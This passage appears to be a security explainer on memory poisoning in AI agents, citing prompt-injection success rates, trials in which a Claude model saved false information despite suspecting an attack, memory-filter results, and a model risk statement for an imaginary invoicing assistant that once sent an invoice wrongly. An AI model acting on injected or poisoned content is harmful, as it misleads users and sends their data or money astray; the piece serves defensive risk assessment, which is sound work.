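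AI developers publish many test results on prompt injection, but we found no detection rate for poisoned memory in their 2026 system cards and security pages. Later cards may include one, so operators should check the card for the exact model they use.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes prompt injection in its agent safety tests. The contents list of one Anthropic card includes adaptive attacks on coding and computer use, and a live bug bounty. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks against connectors (links to outside services).

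The closest published results are these:

| System | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent | Without extra safeguards | 31.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent | With safeguards | 0.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General prompt injection, 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General prompt injection, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
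| GPT-5.6 Sol | General prompt injection, up to 15 attempts | 20.0% |

VentureBeat reports the results for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the browser result for Opus 5. The other three results come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). These improvements are impressive and probably also make it harder to get obvious commands into memory.

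Using 0.2% for w would still be a mistake, because these tests measure whether hostile text hijacks the agent, and the table doesn't show how often the agent would save a false but ordinary-looking preference like m412. An agent may also store something it distrusts. In ten trials by the security blog Embrace The Red, described in *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Claude Opus 4.7 questioned the request or suspected an attack every time, but saved the false information in five. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

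Developers say more about records and controls. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that its managed agents read and write memory with ordinary file tools, so a log of tool calls should show when an agent opened a memory file. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that an audit log identifies the agent and session behind each memory, and that developers can restore earlier versions. The audit log is useful, but for m412 it would lead only to session 118 and its forty emails. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to validate every memory write, quarantine content that breaks the rules and send suspicious inputs to a person. These controls are sensible, but an operator can't derive e from AWS's advice.

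### What a candid risk statement contains

Without published rates, operators have to test their own products and explain the results. A customer needs at least the following information to judge the remaining risk:

- Which memory writes and retrievals the operator logs, which it does not, and how long it keeps the records.
- Detection and false-positive rates, with the number of cases, the test date and the versions of the detector and model.
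- Whether the testers knew how the detector worked and adapted their attacks to it.
- The longest time a poisoned entry could plausibly remain, including its copies.
- What the agent can do without asking anyone, such as sending files or changing payment details.
- What past investigations could not determine.

A residual-risk statement should include the detector's false-positive rate, because a detector can keep out all poison by rejecting every memory. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that gives each new memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out poison but left the agent with no useful memories. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with the highest possible trust score, and 54 of them were poisoned. The statement should also name the model, because the filter's results differed so much between these two.

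Two statements about the same imaginary product, an email and invoicing assistant called Ledgerline, show the difference. The weak version might read:

> Ledgerline protects your assistant's memory. In testing, our detector blocked 95% of memory attacks with no false alarms. We keep detailed audit logs and investigate every incident.

A candid version could say:

> Ledgerline can store false information from an email and act on it later. We log every memory write with its source message, and every entry placed in the prompt, for 12 months. We do not log changes made by customers' own plug-ins. In August 2026, we tested detector version 2.4 with the current model. The detector caught 38 of 40 published attacks. A tester who knew its rules then wrote 40 new attacks, and it caught 22 (55%; 95% confidence interval 40% to 69%). It flagged none of 60 harmless entries, but the true false-positive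 rate could still be about 5%. Entries do not expire, so a poisoned entry could remain for a year or longer if nobody reviews them. Without approval, Ledgerline can send invoices to any address already in your contacts. It needs approval for new addresses and all payments. In June, a stored entry caused one invoice to go to the wrong company. We could not determine whether the sender intended this, or whether other customers received the same email.

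Everything in the weak statement could be true, since 95% is the detection rate for published attacks and the test raised no false alarms. But with the other illustrative values from earlier, a 5% miss rate gives 0.2 expected harmful actions from a month's hostile inputs, while the 45% miss rate from the adaptive test gives 1.8. The confidence interval for the adaptive test alone gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.4.

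Customers can also act on the candid statement, for example by reviewing stored entries every month instead of once a year, removing doubtful addresses from their contacts, or requiring approval for every invoice. A customer who read only the weak statement would have little reason to do any of these.
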